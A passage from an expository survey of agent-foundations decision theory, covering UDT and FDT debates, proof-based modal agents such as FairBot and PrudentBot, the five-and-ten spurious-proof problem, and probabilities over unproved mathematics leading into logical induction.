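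Soares and Fallenstein illustrate the first change with a blackmailer who can predict an AI system perfectly. He has a virus that, once released, will cost both of them at least $150 million unless the system pays him $100 million. He releases it only if he is confident that the system will pay. Once the virus is out, CDT favors paying, because paying loses less. A UDT agent refuses, because it evaluates policies from before the release, when a policy of paying loses $100 million and a policy of refusing loses nothing.

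Functional decision theory (FDT) is a later relative of UDT. Yudkowsky and Soares write it in the same form as its rivals, where $V$ is utility, $x$ is what the agent has observed and $P$ is its probability distribution:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{EDT:}\quad & \arg\max_a\, E[V \mid \text{Act}=a,\ \text{Obs}=x]\\
\text{CDT:}\quad & \arg\max_a\, E[V \mid do(\text{Act}=a),\ \text{Obs}=x]\\
\text{FDT:}\quad & \arg\max_a\, E[V \mid do(\text{FDT}(P,G,x)=a)]
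\end{aligned}$$

Judea Pearl's *do* operation sets a variable to a chosen value and recalculates only what lies downstream of it in a graph $G$. In CDT the variable is the physical act, and the graph shows what causes what. In FDT the variable is the output of the agent's decision function, and the graph has to show everything that depends on that output, including other people's predictions of it.

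Nobody knows how to obtain such a graph in general. Yudkowsky and Soares first write FDT with an operation for supposing that any logical sentence is true. They say it is unclear how to define this operation, so they make the graph an input instead. Pearl explained how to learn causal graphs from observation and experiment. Yudkowsky and Soares write that the lack of a similar account for logical dependence is perhaps the largest open problem for FDT. FDT therefore assumes a solution to the problem posed in the box on logical counterfactuals. Agents that search for proofs about their own actions need no graph, but they have other faults.

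### Winning on fair problems

In the 2014 agenda, Soares and Fallenstein already claim that UDT systematically outperforms CDT, citing Daniel Hintze's 2014 thesis, *Problem Class Dominance in Predictive Dilemmas*. No theory can win on every problem, since a mind reader could always give a million dollars only to followers of a different theory. It makes more sense to compare theories on a suitable class of problems, as the thesis's title suggests.

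Yudkowsky and Soares call a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on its behavior in that problem. This rules out a predictor who scans brains and punishes people for following causal decision theory. They count Newcomb's problem as fair because the predictor cares only whether the agent takes one box. They know of no fair problem in which functional decision theory systematically does worse than a rival theory.

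Yudkowsky and Soares also give an example that the definition can't handle. In this game, players are punished if they do the same thing as a stored copy of an FDT agent. The FDT agent always loses, while followers of CDT and EDT might win. The punishment depends only on behavior, but the game is plainly unfair to the FDT agent. The right comparison might be a game in which the CDT agent has to act differently from a stored CDT agent, but they don't know how to translate problems in this way in general. They concede that they have no formal account of what makes a decision theory optimal.

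A deeper difficulty is that "depends only on" can be read in more than one way. Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who refereed the paper for a journal, points out in *On Functional Decision Theory* that EDT will often beat FDT if "depends" means evidential dependence. A causal theorist will say that Newcomb's problem is unfair, because the outcome also depends on the contents of a box that the agent cannot affect. Deciding which problems are fair therefore requires deciding what depends on a choice, which is the original dispute.

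Schwarz also describes a man deciding whether to have children. He is certain they would make his life miserable, but he believes his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT's answer had been to remain childless, he would probably not exist, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. Under FDT, he should therefore have children, which leaves him worse off than someone who follows causal decision theory.

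### Losing money and wanting to change

A test based on exploitation looks more objective, because one can count the money. Soares and Fallenstein use it against both older theories. In their case against EDT, an AI system assigns a 0.4% chance to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher knows whether the scandal has happened and can predict the system perfectly. He asks the system for $100 million if either there is no scandal and he predicts that it will pay, or there is a scandal and he predicts that it will refuse. He explains all this in his message.

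Once the message arrives, an EDT agent pays, because paying would be evidence that there is no scandal, even though it does not prevent one. A system that pays loses $100.2 million on average (99.6% of $100 million plus 0.4% of $150 million), while one that refuses loses $0.6 million. CDT passes this test but fails the one with the virus.

UDT can also do badly. Soares and Fallenstein describe a game, due to Vladimir Slepnev, in which a human and a UDT agent each write down a number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number they wrote in dollars. Otherwise both get nothing. A human who knows only that UDT is good at prediction writes 9, and the agent, predicting this, writes 1 and gets only $1.

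The test also can't be that a good agent never pays a blackmailer. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a blackmailer who asks for $1,000 to prevent $1,000,000 of damage and sometimes mistakenly blackmails people who would refuse. A policy of refusing costs less if he blackmails fewer than one in a thousand of them, and an FDT agent pays if he blackmails more. There is also disagreement about whom to compare. Yudkowsky and Soares compare payers with refusers in general, whereas Schwarz compares only people who have already received the threat, among whom the payers do better.

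Another possible test is whether an agent using a decision theory would choose to keep using it. Soares and Fallenstein take this idea from the philosophers Brian Skyrms and Christopher Meacham. CDT fails this test. A CDT agent that expects to be copied and then to play against its copy would rewrite itself to cooperate, because that raises its payoff from 1 to 2. After the copying, it would see no reason to make the change.

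The rewritten agent has no further wish to change, but it is still vulnerable to blackmail. It acts on the causal counterfactuals that held when it rewrote itself. If the blackmailer copied its source code before then, it treats his prediction as something it can't influence, so it pays. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that a CDT agent in this position might give up $49 million to avoid a patch that would make it refuse. Requiring a theory to approve of itself therefore rules out CDT but doesn't guarantee a better theory. Yudkowsky and Soares say that, as far as they know, FDT approves of itself in fair problems, but this claim depends on which problems count as fair.

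### Intuitions about a bomb

Philosophers also usually test a theory against their judgments about particular cases. In William MacAskill's best-known case against FDT, from *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the last person in the universe must take one of two open boxes. The box on the right is empty and costs $100 to take. The box on the left is free but contains a bomb that will burn the person to death. A long-dead predictor put the bomb there because her simulation showed that the person would choose the box on the right. She makes one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions.

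Under FDT, the person should take the left box and burn, because if FDT's output were "left", the simulation would almost certainly have shown this and there would be no bomb. MacAskill objects that someone who knows exactly what each option will bring should choose the better one, a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs.

Abram Demski replied that UDT, at least, has a clear standard, expected utility according to the prior. By that standard the left box is better unless burning to death is as bad as losing 10²⁶ dollars. He compares complaints about the bomb to those of a gambler who took excellent odds and lost. MacAskill thinks it makes no sense to go by the prior. His example is that if you expected to prefer avocado sandwiches and then found that you like hummus better, you should eat hummus. Demski answers that the policy "eat whichever I turn out to like" has the highest expected utility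 by the prior, so following UDT also means eating hummus. The two approaches can lead to different choices when how someone would react to an observation also affects what happens in cases where they don't make it. The bomb is such a case, because a person who would take the left box even on seeing a bomb will almost always find no bomb there.

Schwarz describes a milder case in which someone can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 and will never face such a choice again. He calls refusing insane, but admits that neither side can prove its case from neutral premises. A reader objected that an FDT agent would never face such a threat if the blackmailer predicted perfectly. Schwarz answered that his blackmailer is fallible, so the situation can occur. He accepts that selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population, but doubts that this is the right test.

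MacAskill suspects the two sides are judging different things. CDT is a standard for judging acts, while much of the case for FDT concerns which decision procedure it is best to have. He thinks a causal theorist can say that defecting is the right act and also that it is better to be the sort of person who cooperates. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) describes the debate as an impasse and proposes a similar resolution. It treats the updateless part of UDT as a theory of which commitments to make in advance, and sets counterfactuals aside as a separate problem.

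### Supposing the impossible

Schwarz's most serious technical objection is that FDT asks an agent to suppose a mathematical falsehood, that a function returns something other than its actual output. In ordinary mathematics, everything follows from a falsehood. If FDT favors taking one box, then supposing that it favors taking two would imply both that the opaque box is empty and that it is full. FDT needs a rule to block the unwanted conclusions, and nobody has stated one.

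MacAskill doubts that there is always a fact about which algorithm a physical process runs. He describes a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign wherever ours doesn't, and vice versa. If the sign has its usual meaning there, the calculator runs a different algorithm from ours, but if its meaning is reversed, the two run the same one. Whether a predictor has run your algorithm could depend on a similar choice of interpretation. Many predictors would not run it at all. One might predict your choice from knowing that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two. In that case FDT would seem to favor taking both boxes, although the appeal of taking one was a large part of the argument for FDT.

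Demski concedes much of this. He says the difficulty of specifying logical counterfactuals would be damning if any other theory could avoid it. He doubts any can, since CDT also requires specifying what would happen if a physical program did something its code rules out. In *Embedded Agency*, he and Garrabrant go further and ask whether any correct counterfactuals exist, but leave the question open.

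Wei Dai raised a different doubt in a comment on MacAskill's essay. Suppose that the predictor's simulation also sees a bomb. A purely selfish person would then take the right box, because the choice makes no difference to them if they are the simulation and saves them if they are real. UDT cannot give this answer, because its utility function ranks whole histories of the world and cannot mark one person in them as "me". Dai thought this acceptable for an AI system but a problem for people, who plausibly have such selfish values. The 2014 agenda asked for the best action relative to any given set of preferences, but UDT cannot represent these selfish ones. A UDT agent also never revises the prior by which it judges policies, so it will keep using that prior even if it is foolish.

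### What academic philosophers share

Academic decision theorists have no agreed test either. Neal counts 57 years of debate about Newcomb's problem without a consensus, and even people who reach the same verdict disagree about the reason. Spencer and Wells, in *Why Take Both Boxes?*, reject the principle behind the usual argument for two-boxing but defend two-boxing on other grounds. General theorems do not settle the matter. Joyce proved that an agent whose preferences meet certain conditions acts as an expected utility maximizer, but Yudkowsky and Soares note that the theorem does not specify how the agent should evaluate hypothetical actions.

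Philosophers do share a way of judging contributions. Schwarz says that a publishable paper makes a significant point, is clear, places itself correctly in the literature and supports its claims with coherent arguments. It doesn't have to convince the referee, and he says published papers rarely convince him. He found that *Functional Decision Theory* made a significant point but met none of the other conditions. He recommended major revisions, and the editors rejected the paper. But *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020), which defended the same theory, was published in the *Journal of Philosophy*, a leading journal in the field. A philosopher could therefore do recognized work on the subject of the 2014 boxes without solving either problem, although MIRI asked for solutions in those boxes.

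### Grading the two boxes

The theory of counterfactuals has a formal statement only in a restricted setting. Demski points out that in a single-player game with fully specified rules, the best policy according to the prior is well defined. Anyone can calculate it and check the result, so there is also a success criterion. But this version has poor fidelity to the original problem, because the rules already specify what would follow from each policy, which is what the 2014 box asked for. People who side with MacAskill on the Bomb thought experiment would also reject scoring policies this way.

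Neither the 2014 agenda nor the later work on FDT formally states the problem of logical counterfactuals. An outsider can reject a proposal that lets identical copies act differently or lets anything follow from a false supposition, but has no way to confirm a good one. The problem has some fidelity, since an accepted answer would supply the graph that FDT needs. But that answer would not settle what one should do, because a causal decision theorist could accept it and still consider it irrelevant to that question. Soares and Fallenstein acknowledged in the supporting paper that a satisfactory answer might not exist, but they did not say what would show that.

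## What provability-logic models captured and what they left out

Decision theorists disagree about what an agent should do against a copy of itself, but it is possible to work out what one given program does against another. At a MIRI workshop in April 2013, researchers replaced the players in the prisoner's dilemma with programs. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes the results, which Soares and Fallenstein cite in the 2014 agenda as a reason for optimism about counterfactual reasoning.

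Each program reads the other's source code and then cooperates or defects once, with the same payoffs as in the game between identical copies. Game theorists had studied this setting since the 1980s. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the program equilibrium, a pair of programs such that neither player could gain by submitting a different one.

The simplest cooperative example is CliqueBot, which cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If one player replaces CliqueBot with a program that defects, the other player's CliqueBot defects too, so the first player gains nothing by switching. But two CliqueBots written in different programming languages also defect against each other. A program could instead run its opponent's code to see what the opponent does, but two such programs would simulate each other forever.

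### Cooperation from proofs

FairBot cooperates if there is a proof in Peano arithmetic (PA) that its opponent will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. As long as PA proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. Barasz and colleagues call a program with this property unexploitable.

FairBot cooperates with a copy of itself. Each copy cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, so mutual defection also looks consistent, but Löb's theorem rules it out. Let $F$ be the sentence "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". By FairBot's definition, a proof of $F$ would make $F$ true, and PA can verify this from the code, so PA proves $\Box F \to F$. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves $F$, and both copies find the proof and cooperate. Barasz and colleagues credit this result to Vladimir Slepnev.

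The argument also covers two FairBots with different code. Let $A$ be the sentence that the first cooperates with the second, and $B$ the sentence that the second cooperates with the first. PA proves $\Box A \to B$ and $\Box B \to A$, hence $\Box(A \wedge B) \to (A \wedge B)$, and Löb's theorem gives $A \wedge B$. The 2014 agenda raises the question of how to treat an opponent that runs the same algorithm in another programming language, and for FairBot the difference in language doesn't matter.

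FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, which cooperates with everyone. Barasz and colleagues consider this a fault, because defecting would earn 3 instead of 2. Some readers may find defection ruthless, so they give the example of someone with a cold who is deciding whether to go out. The virus could mutate and put its host in hospital but almost certainly won't, so it formally "cooperates". People still don't feel obliged to cooperate in return by going out and infecting their friends.

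PrudentBot corrects the fault. It cooperates if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot and PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects. PA+1 is PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent. PrudentBot needs the stronger system because FairBot defects against DefectBot only when there is no proof that DefectBot cooperates, and PA cannot prove that any statement lacks a proof.

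### Calculating the result of a match

These definitions can be written in GL, or Gödel–Löb logic, a simple logic whose symbol $\Box$ means "PA proves". Anything GL proves about boxes is also a theorem of PA, whatever sentences one puts inside them. With $FB$, $PB$ and $DB$ for the three programs and $\bot$ for a contradiction, the definitions are

$$\begin{aligned}
[FB(X)=C] &\leftrightarrow \Box[X(FB)=C]\\
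[PB(X)=C] &\leftrightarrow \Box[X(PB)=C]\wedge\Box\big(\neg\Box\bot\to[X(DB)=D]\big)
\end{aligned}$$

The formula $\neg\Box\bot$ expresses PA's consistency. Barasz and colleagues call a program a modal agent if a formula of this sort determines its move and mentions the opponent's behavior only inside a box. A theorem about GL guarantees that two such formulas that refer to each other have exactly one solution, up to provable equivalence.

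Finding the solution takes only bookkeeping. Imagine a series of worlds numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, and count $\Box A$ as true in a world if $A$ is true in every lower-numbered one. World 0 has no worlds below it, so every boxed sentence is true there. One can then fill in the moves world by world. Each boxed sentence can change from true to false once and never changes back, so the moves eventually settle, and the settled moves are the ones the programs actually make. In this table, the move of the program named first comes first:

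| Match | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot and FairBot | C, C | C, C | C, C |
| FairBot and DefectBot | C, D | D, D | D, D |
| PrudentBot and FairBot | C, C | C, C | C, C |
| PrudentBot and DefectBot | C, D | D, D | D, D |
| PrudentBot and CooperateBot | C, C | C, C | D, C |

Against DefectBot, PrudentBot cooperates in world 0, where everything counts as proved, but defects from world 1 on because DefectBot defected in world 0. PrudentBot's extra test requires its opponent to defect against DefectBot in every lower world except world 0. FairBot passes this test, as the second row of the table shows. CooperateBot fails it from world 2 on, where the test includes world 1. If PrudentBot used PA for both conditions, the test would also include world 0, where FairBot cooperates with DefectBot, so PrudentBot would defect against FairBot.

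Barasz and colleagues also prove that PrudentBot needs some test of this kind, because a modal agent that considers only how its opponent treats it cannot both cooperate with FairBot and defect against CooperateBot. Two of the researchers wrote a program that checks the paper's results.

### Five dollars or ten

Programs that reason about their own code can also go wrong. *Embedded Agency* describes an agent that can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and tries to get as much money as possible. It spends a long time looking for a proof of the form "if I take the five I get $x$, and if I take the ten I get $y$". It takes the five if it finds such a proof with $x$ greater than $y$, and otherwise it takes the ten.

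Let $S$ be the sentence "if the agent takes the five it gets 5, and if it takes the ten it gets 0". If there were a proof of $S$, the agent would find it and take the five. The first half of $S$ would then be true because the agent would get 5, and the second half would be true because "if P then Q" is true whenever P is false. So if $S$ is provable, it is true. PA proves this implication, so by Löb's theorem it also proves $S$, and the agent takes the five.

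Such a proof is called spurious, although everything in it is correct. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* credits Benya Fallenstein with noticing the danger. A reader objects in *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* that "the agent proves $S$" might mean that a proof exists or that the agent's own search finds one, and the argument works only if the proof is short enough for the search to reach. Demski and Garrabrant also admit to rigging the example slightly, since their agent takes the ten by default and needs a proof to take the five. If it acted on the first proof it found about both bills, its choice would depend on its search order.

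One remedy, called "playing chicken with the universe", is for the agent to take an action immediately whenever it finds a proof that it won't take that action. The world's code guarantees 10 for taking the ten, so a proof that taking it yields 0 would amount to a proof that the agent doesn't take it. An agent that found this proof would take the ten, which would make the proof's conclusion false. If PA proves only truths, no such proof exists. In a report MIRI released in October 2014, its research associate Tsvi Benson-Tilsen showed that this rule is the only way to guarantee optimal behavior for a class of simple agents that know the order of their own proof search.

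### When proof-based UDT is optimal

Slepnev wrote a version of updateless decision theory (UDT) in provability logic, known as modal UDT. It goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst and checks whether Peano arithmetic (PA) proves that some action leads to each one. It takes the first action for which it finds such a proof, or a default action if it finds none. In the five-and-ten problem, it first searches for an action that yields 10, and PA can prove from the world's code that taking the ten does. PA could not also prove that taking the five yields 10, because the agent might then act on that proof and get 5, which would make the proved statement false.

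In this setting, "fair problem" has an exact definition, which it lacks in the broader debate about decision theory. A problem is fair if GL proves that any two agents that take the same action get the same outcome. For every fair problem, modal UDT gets the best outcome available to any agent, provided it searches for proofs in PA plus some suitable true axiom. Fallenstein first chose the axioms separately for each problem. *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* reports that a strong enough axiom about consistency works. The proof uses a lemma that the researchers thought was unpublished folklore until they found it in the work of the logician George Boolos.

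No version of modal UDT is best on every fair problem. For any modal decision theory, one can design a problem that computes the theory's choice and gives the best outcome only to agents that choose something else. This problem is still fair by the definition, since the outcome depends only on agents' actions and not on their code.

Results are worse when the outcome depends on what PA proves about the agent's action. In one problem, the agent wins if PA proves that it presses the left button, and in another, it wins if PA proves that it presses the right one. Always pressing left solves the first problem and always pressing right solves the second, but no modal decision theory solves both. Everything counts as proved in world 0, so an agent following such a theory presses the same button there in both problems. For PA to prove that the agent presses a button, the agent must press it in every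 world, including world 0, so it loses at least one of the problems.

### Putting the missing parts back

Barasz and colleagues call the setup artificial, especially the perfectly reliable exchange of source code, and claim only that their theorems show robust cooperation is possible. A toy model is supposed to isolate one difficulty, so its omissions are not faults in themselves. It is fairer to judge the model by what happens when researchers add the omitted features back.

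A limit on the length of proofs is the easiest to restore, at least in part. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, explain how to do this with a bounded version of Löb's theorem, which Andrew Critch published in 2019. Two copies of FairBot that may use only proofs of at most $k$ symbols still cooperate if $k$ is large enough. The proof each copy needs refers to its own search for a proof, but this doesn't cause an endless regress, because the proof only has to mention the number $k$, which takes about $\log k$ digits, and does not have to reproduce the search. The search is now finite but still far too long to run, so Duclaux and colleagues determine the programs' moves by proving theorems about them.

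PrudentBot is harder to adapt because it relies on proving that another program's search fails. When proof length is unlimited, it can use PA+1 for this. When proof length is limited, as Duclaux and colleagues point out, it can only be given a larger limit. The results of some bounded matches depend on whether PA can prove its own consistency for proofs of about $k$ symbols within about $k$ symbols, and nobody knows whether it can.

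Duclaux and colleagues also relax the assumption of transparent source code. Each program receives a probability distribution over possible opponents instead of the opponent's code. It cooperates if it assigns a high enough probability to opponents with which it would cooperate. They measure transparency by the fraction of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that this information removes, and they test eight programs. When programs required a probability of 0.8 and the information described the opponent's behavior, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 was mutual defection. From 0.48 upwards, every simulated population ended in full cooperation. Programs that required certainty needed complete transparency. (These figures assume that the consistency proofs do not fit within the limit. If they do fit, high transparency still leads to cooperation, but without a single threshold.)

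They also prove that if each player could always change what their program does without changing what the opponent sees, the only stable outcomes with fixed programs would be those of the ordinary game. In the prisoner's dilemma, that means mutual defection.

The payoffs are an odder omission, because they appear nowhere in the code of FairBot or PrudentBot. *Modal combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* considers a version of the dilemma in which a lone defector gets 10. Two PrudentBots still cooperate and get 2 each, although the players could average 5 each by choosing randomly among suitable programs, so that chance decides who exploits whom. In matching pennies, where one player wants the coins to match and the other wants them to differ, modal agents have no equilibrium. They are deterministic, and for any finite collection of them, another modal agent beats them all.

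Modal agents do not learn from experience either. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* studies agents that assign probabilities to mathematical statements, and finds that they still have trouble with spurious reasoning. An agent that wrongly thinks an action is bad never takes it, and so never finds out that it was wrong. The suggested fix is to take every action occasionally at random, which serves the same purpose as the chicken rule. Interest in modal agents was fading by then. One commenter on the post about other games called them "increasingly deprecated" and preferred to study decision theory using probabilities for mathematical statements.

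The most damaging weakness, for a theory of counterfactuals, is that an agent's success can depend on how someone writes the problem down. Newcomb's problem is fair when a perfect predictor runs the agent's program to see what it will do, and in that version modal UDT takes one box and gets $1,000,000. If the predictor instead fills the opaque box only if PA proves that the agent will take one box, modal UDT still takes one box but gets nothing, while a program that always takes one box, without any reasoning, gets $1,000,000. Modal UDT gets nothing because it takes both boxes in one of the lowest worlds, so PA cannot prove that it takes one, and the predictor leaves the opaque box empty.

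Giving the predictor a stronger system doesn't reliably help. *PA 100 cannot always predict modal UDT* finds that even a version of modal UDT that moves to stronger systems as it searches can lose to an agent that always takes the same action. This is awkward because UDT was meant to do well when others predict its actions.

### What outsiders could do, and did

Someone outside MIRI could define a new program, calculate how it plays against the others and prove a theorem about it. The forum post *Yet more modal combat*, which proposes another modal agent, is a small example. Barasz and colleagues list open problems, including games with more than two players and agents that reason with probabilities. Game theorists already had a literature on programs that read each other's code, so an outsider had somewhere to publish.

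Some later work replaces proof with simulation. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, discuss a FairBot that cooperates with some small probability and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the result. Two such programs simulate each other until eventually one cooperates without simulating, which ends the chain. With three players, each simulation starts almost two more on average, so the number of simulations grows.

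Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, show that some programs cooperate with each other when one would expect them to defect. They argue that even single matches between such programs are poorly understood. One of their open problems was what happens when bounded FairBot meets CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect.

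Duclaux and colleagues, a group led from ETH Zürich that had no part in posing the question, worked out for a specific proof system how FairBot and CupodBot play against each other. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout FairBot's code produces CupodBot, and the same swap turns any proof into another proof of equal length, so the two programs must make opposite moves. FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so FairBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. The proof checker Lean confirmed this and the group's other results, using 159,000 lines of code written mostly by AI agents.

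Language models can also play such games with ordinary code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, had models predict what programs would do and submit their own, which included cooperative, payoff-maximizing and deceptive programs. This line of research has become a branch of game theory that studies what programs do when they can read each other's code, whereas the problem in the 2014 agenda was what an agent should suppose about actions it will not take.

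### Grading the toy problem and the original

The question of how two given modal agents play each other can be stated formally, and a computer can check the answer. The same is true of the question of whether an unexploitable program can cooperate with differently written copies of itself. PrudentBot is an example of a program that can.

The question of which modal agent is best is less well posed. Barasz and colleagues show that if two modal agents behave differently against some modal agent, then another modal agent cooperates with the first and defects against the second. For example, TrollBot cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot, so it defects against agents that sensibly defect against DefectBot. No agent can therefore do at least as well as every other against all opponents, and Barasz and colleagues list finding a natural definition of "best" as an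 open problem. Decision theory's lack of a test for success is thus a problem even in this small, exactly specified setting.

The toy model captures little of the problem of logical counterfactuals. FairBot and PrudentBot show that programs can coordinate without physically affecting each other, but they follow a fixed rule about proofs and don't compare the consequences of their options. Modal UDT does compare consequences, by treating "what would happen if I did this" as "what PA proves would follow if I did this". This works on fair problems, given a suitable axiom, but it can leave the agent with an empty box on problems with a predictor, which motivated the search for logical counterfactuals.

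## Assigning probabilities to unproved mathematics

FairBot and modal UDT act on proofs, but most reasoning has to be done without them. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a complicated Rube Goldberg machine that drops a ball into one of two chutes. Someone who knows exactly how the machine works may still not know which chute the ball will fall into, because tracing its path would take too long. This is logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts that follow from what one knows but that one has not yet worked out.

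Standard probability theory does not allow for uncertainty about unproved mathematics. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows logically from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2. A statement must be at least as probable as anything that implies it, so an ideal reasoner would have to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. The statistician I. J. Good recognized this difficulty in 1950.

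The 2014 agenda has two boxed questions on this topic. The first, impossible possibilities, is how a reasoner with limited deduction can approximate probabilities over complete theories. The second, logical priors, is which starting probabilities are satisfactory. Soares and Fallenstein admit that it is "not yet clear which properties are desirable" in a logical prior, or which are possible. Which properties are desirable is partly a matter of judgment, but mathematicians could prove results about which are possible, and had already started to do so.

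### Coherence, and why no program achieves it

The standard ideal comes from the logician Haim Gaifman, who published it in 1964. Probabilities $P$ for the sentences of arithmetic are coherent if they meet three conditions:

- $P(A)=1$ whenever Peano arithmetic (PA) proves $A$;
- $P(A)=0$ whenever PA refutes $A$;
- $P(A\vee B)=P(A)+P(B)$ whenever PA proves that $A$ and $B$ are not both true.

Gaifman showed that every coherent assignment of probabilities is a weighted mixture of complete theories, which are consistent and settle every sentence. Suppose PA decides neither $A$ nor $B$ but proves that $A$ implies $B$. A complete theory that extends PA can then make both true, only $B$ true, or neither. If these cases have weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, $A$ has probability 0.2 and $B$ has probability 0.7.

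No program can calculate coherent probabilities for every sentence. If one could, a program $q$ could use it to calculate the probability of "$q$ outputs 1", then output 1 if that probability is below one half and 0 otherwise. PA can prove what $q$ outputs by following the calculation, so coherence requires the probability to be 1 if $q$ outputs 1 and 0 if $q$ outputs 0. But $q$ outputs 1 only when the probability is below one half, and 0 only when it is at least one half, so either output leads to a contradiction.

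A program can at best produce estimates that approach coherent probabilities over time. In 2012, Abram Demski described an algorithm that does this. Coherence in the limit is a weak requirement, though. A reasoner could meet it and still be certain, until it finished running a program, both that the program would output 0 and that it would output 1.

### A desirable prior that nobody can approximate

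In 2013 Marcus Hutter and colleagues defined a prior with two further desirable properties. It is non-dogmatic, which means that it gives a sentence probability 0 only if the sentence can be disproved and 1 only if it can be proved. It also generalizes from examples, a property called Gaifman inductivity. For example, as a reasoner checks more steps of a program without seeing it print a 7, its confidence that the program never prints a 7 should approach certainty.

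In the same year, Will Sawin and Demski proved that no algorithm can approximate this prior. According to Garrabrant and colleagues, this theorem rules out computable approximations to any beliefs that are non-dogmatic, Gaifman inductive and coherent in even a very weak sense.

A simpler version shows where the trouble comes from. Suppose the ideal probabilities are fully coherent, and the probability of any universal claim is the limit, as $n$ grows, of the probability that its first $n$ instances are all true. If the program never prints a 7, PA can prove this for each step separately, so every instance has probability 1 and so does the universal claim. If the program does print a 7, PA can prove that too, and the claim has probability 0. Repeating the argument for more complicated sentences gives probability 1 to every truth of arithmetic and 0 to every falsehood. An algorithm that approximated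 these probabilities could therefore be used to define arithmetical truth within arithmetic, by calling a sentence true if its estimates eventually stay above one half. Alfred Tarski proved that no such definition exists.

*At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) uses Tarski's theorem in the same way against a family of priors that Gaifman and Marc Snir proposed in 1982. These priors give probability 1 to all arithmetical truths, so no formula of arithmetic can define any of them.

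Sawin and Demski answered a well-posed part of a vague question. The prior was precisely defined, and anyone could check the proof that no algorithm approximates it. The result ruled out one candidate and showed that some attractive properties are incompatible, but it did not settle which of them a reasoner should give up.

### Two partial methods

Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016), in *Inductive Coherence*, wanted a reasoner's probabilities to respect logical relationships between sentences before the reasoner can prove those relationships. Their main condition applies to any three lists of sentences for which a program can write out the $n$th entry in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$. If, for every $n$, it is provable that exactly one of the three $n$th sentences is true, then the sum of the probabilities the reasoner assigns them at stage $n$ must approach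 1 as $n$ grows.

This condition forces the probabilities of a list of theorems to go to 1, even if their proofs grow so fast that the reasoner never catches up. Suppose the first list consists of theorems and the other two only of contradictions. The probabilities of the contradictions go to zero, so those of the theorems must go to 1. The paper gives an algorithm that achieves this, a variant of Demski's. It picks random programs, treats the output of each as a list of claims, and accepts a list if it finds no contradiction with what it has already accepted. The probability of a sentence is the chance that the algorithm accepts it.

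Someone who can't calculate the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π should give a 10% probability to its being a 7, but the method's definition still doesn't lead a reasoner to that number.

Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor (2016), in *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, started from such frequencies. Their algorithm observes the results of small computations and chooses among forecasters who predict larger ones. Choosing by total error, the usual method, fails when answers take longer and longer to arrive. In their example, forecasters predict one fair coin once, a second 10 times, a third 100 times and so on, and learn how each coin landed only after making all their predictions about it. The penalty for each prediction is the square of its error.

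| Total penalty | Always says 50% | Always certain of heads |
|---|---|---|
| After three tails (111 predictions) | 27.75 | 111 |
| After a head on the fourth coin (1,111 predictions) | 277.75 | 111 |

One lucky coin puts the gambler ahead of the forecaster who has the right probabilities, and one unlucky coin puts the gambler behind again. The algorithm therefore compares forecasters only on predictions they made after learning the answer to the previous prediction compared, so each coin counts at most once. It then converges to the best possible predictions wherever one of its forecasters makes them. Convergence may take extraordinarily long, and the paper says that even calling its time bounds "weak" is an understatement. There was also no reason to expect the algorithm's probabilities to be coherent, so those it gave a claim and its negation might not add up to 1.

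Each method had a property the other lacked. *Inductive Coherence* left open how to combine its approach with algorithms that learn frequencies, and stipulating both properties would only have lengthened the list of desiderata.

### Prices that no efficient trader can beat

*Logical Induction*, which came out in September 2016, presents a single criterion that Garrabrant thought of. The paper treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a reasoner that gives a sentence a probability of 70% must buy or sell shares in it at 70 cents.

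The idea goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, who defended the laws of probability by showing that anyone who breaks them will accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. This standard is too strict for mathematics, because a bookmaker who knows one theorem the reasoner doesn't can make a sure profit. Ian Hacking in 1967 and Ellery Eells in 1990 called for a weaker standard, and Garrabrant and colleagues supplied one by limiting how much computation the bookmaker can use.

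Their definition has three parts:

- A *market* is a computable sequence of price lists $\mathbb P_1,\mathbb P_2,\dots$, one for each day, with every price between 0 and 1.
- A *deductive process* is a growing sequence of finite sets $D_1\subseteq D_2\subseteq\dots$, where $D_n$ might contain every theorem that PA can prove in at most $n$ characters.
- A *trader* is a sequence of strategies $T_1,T_2,\dots$, where $T_n$ says how many shares to buy or sell on day $n$, depending on the prices so far. A trader is efficient if it can produce $T_n$ in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$.

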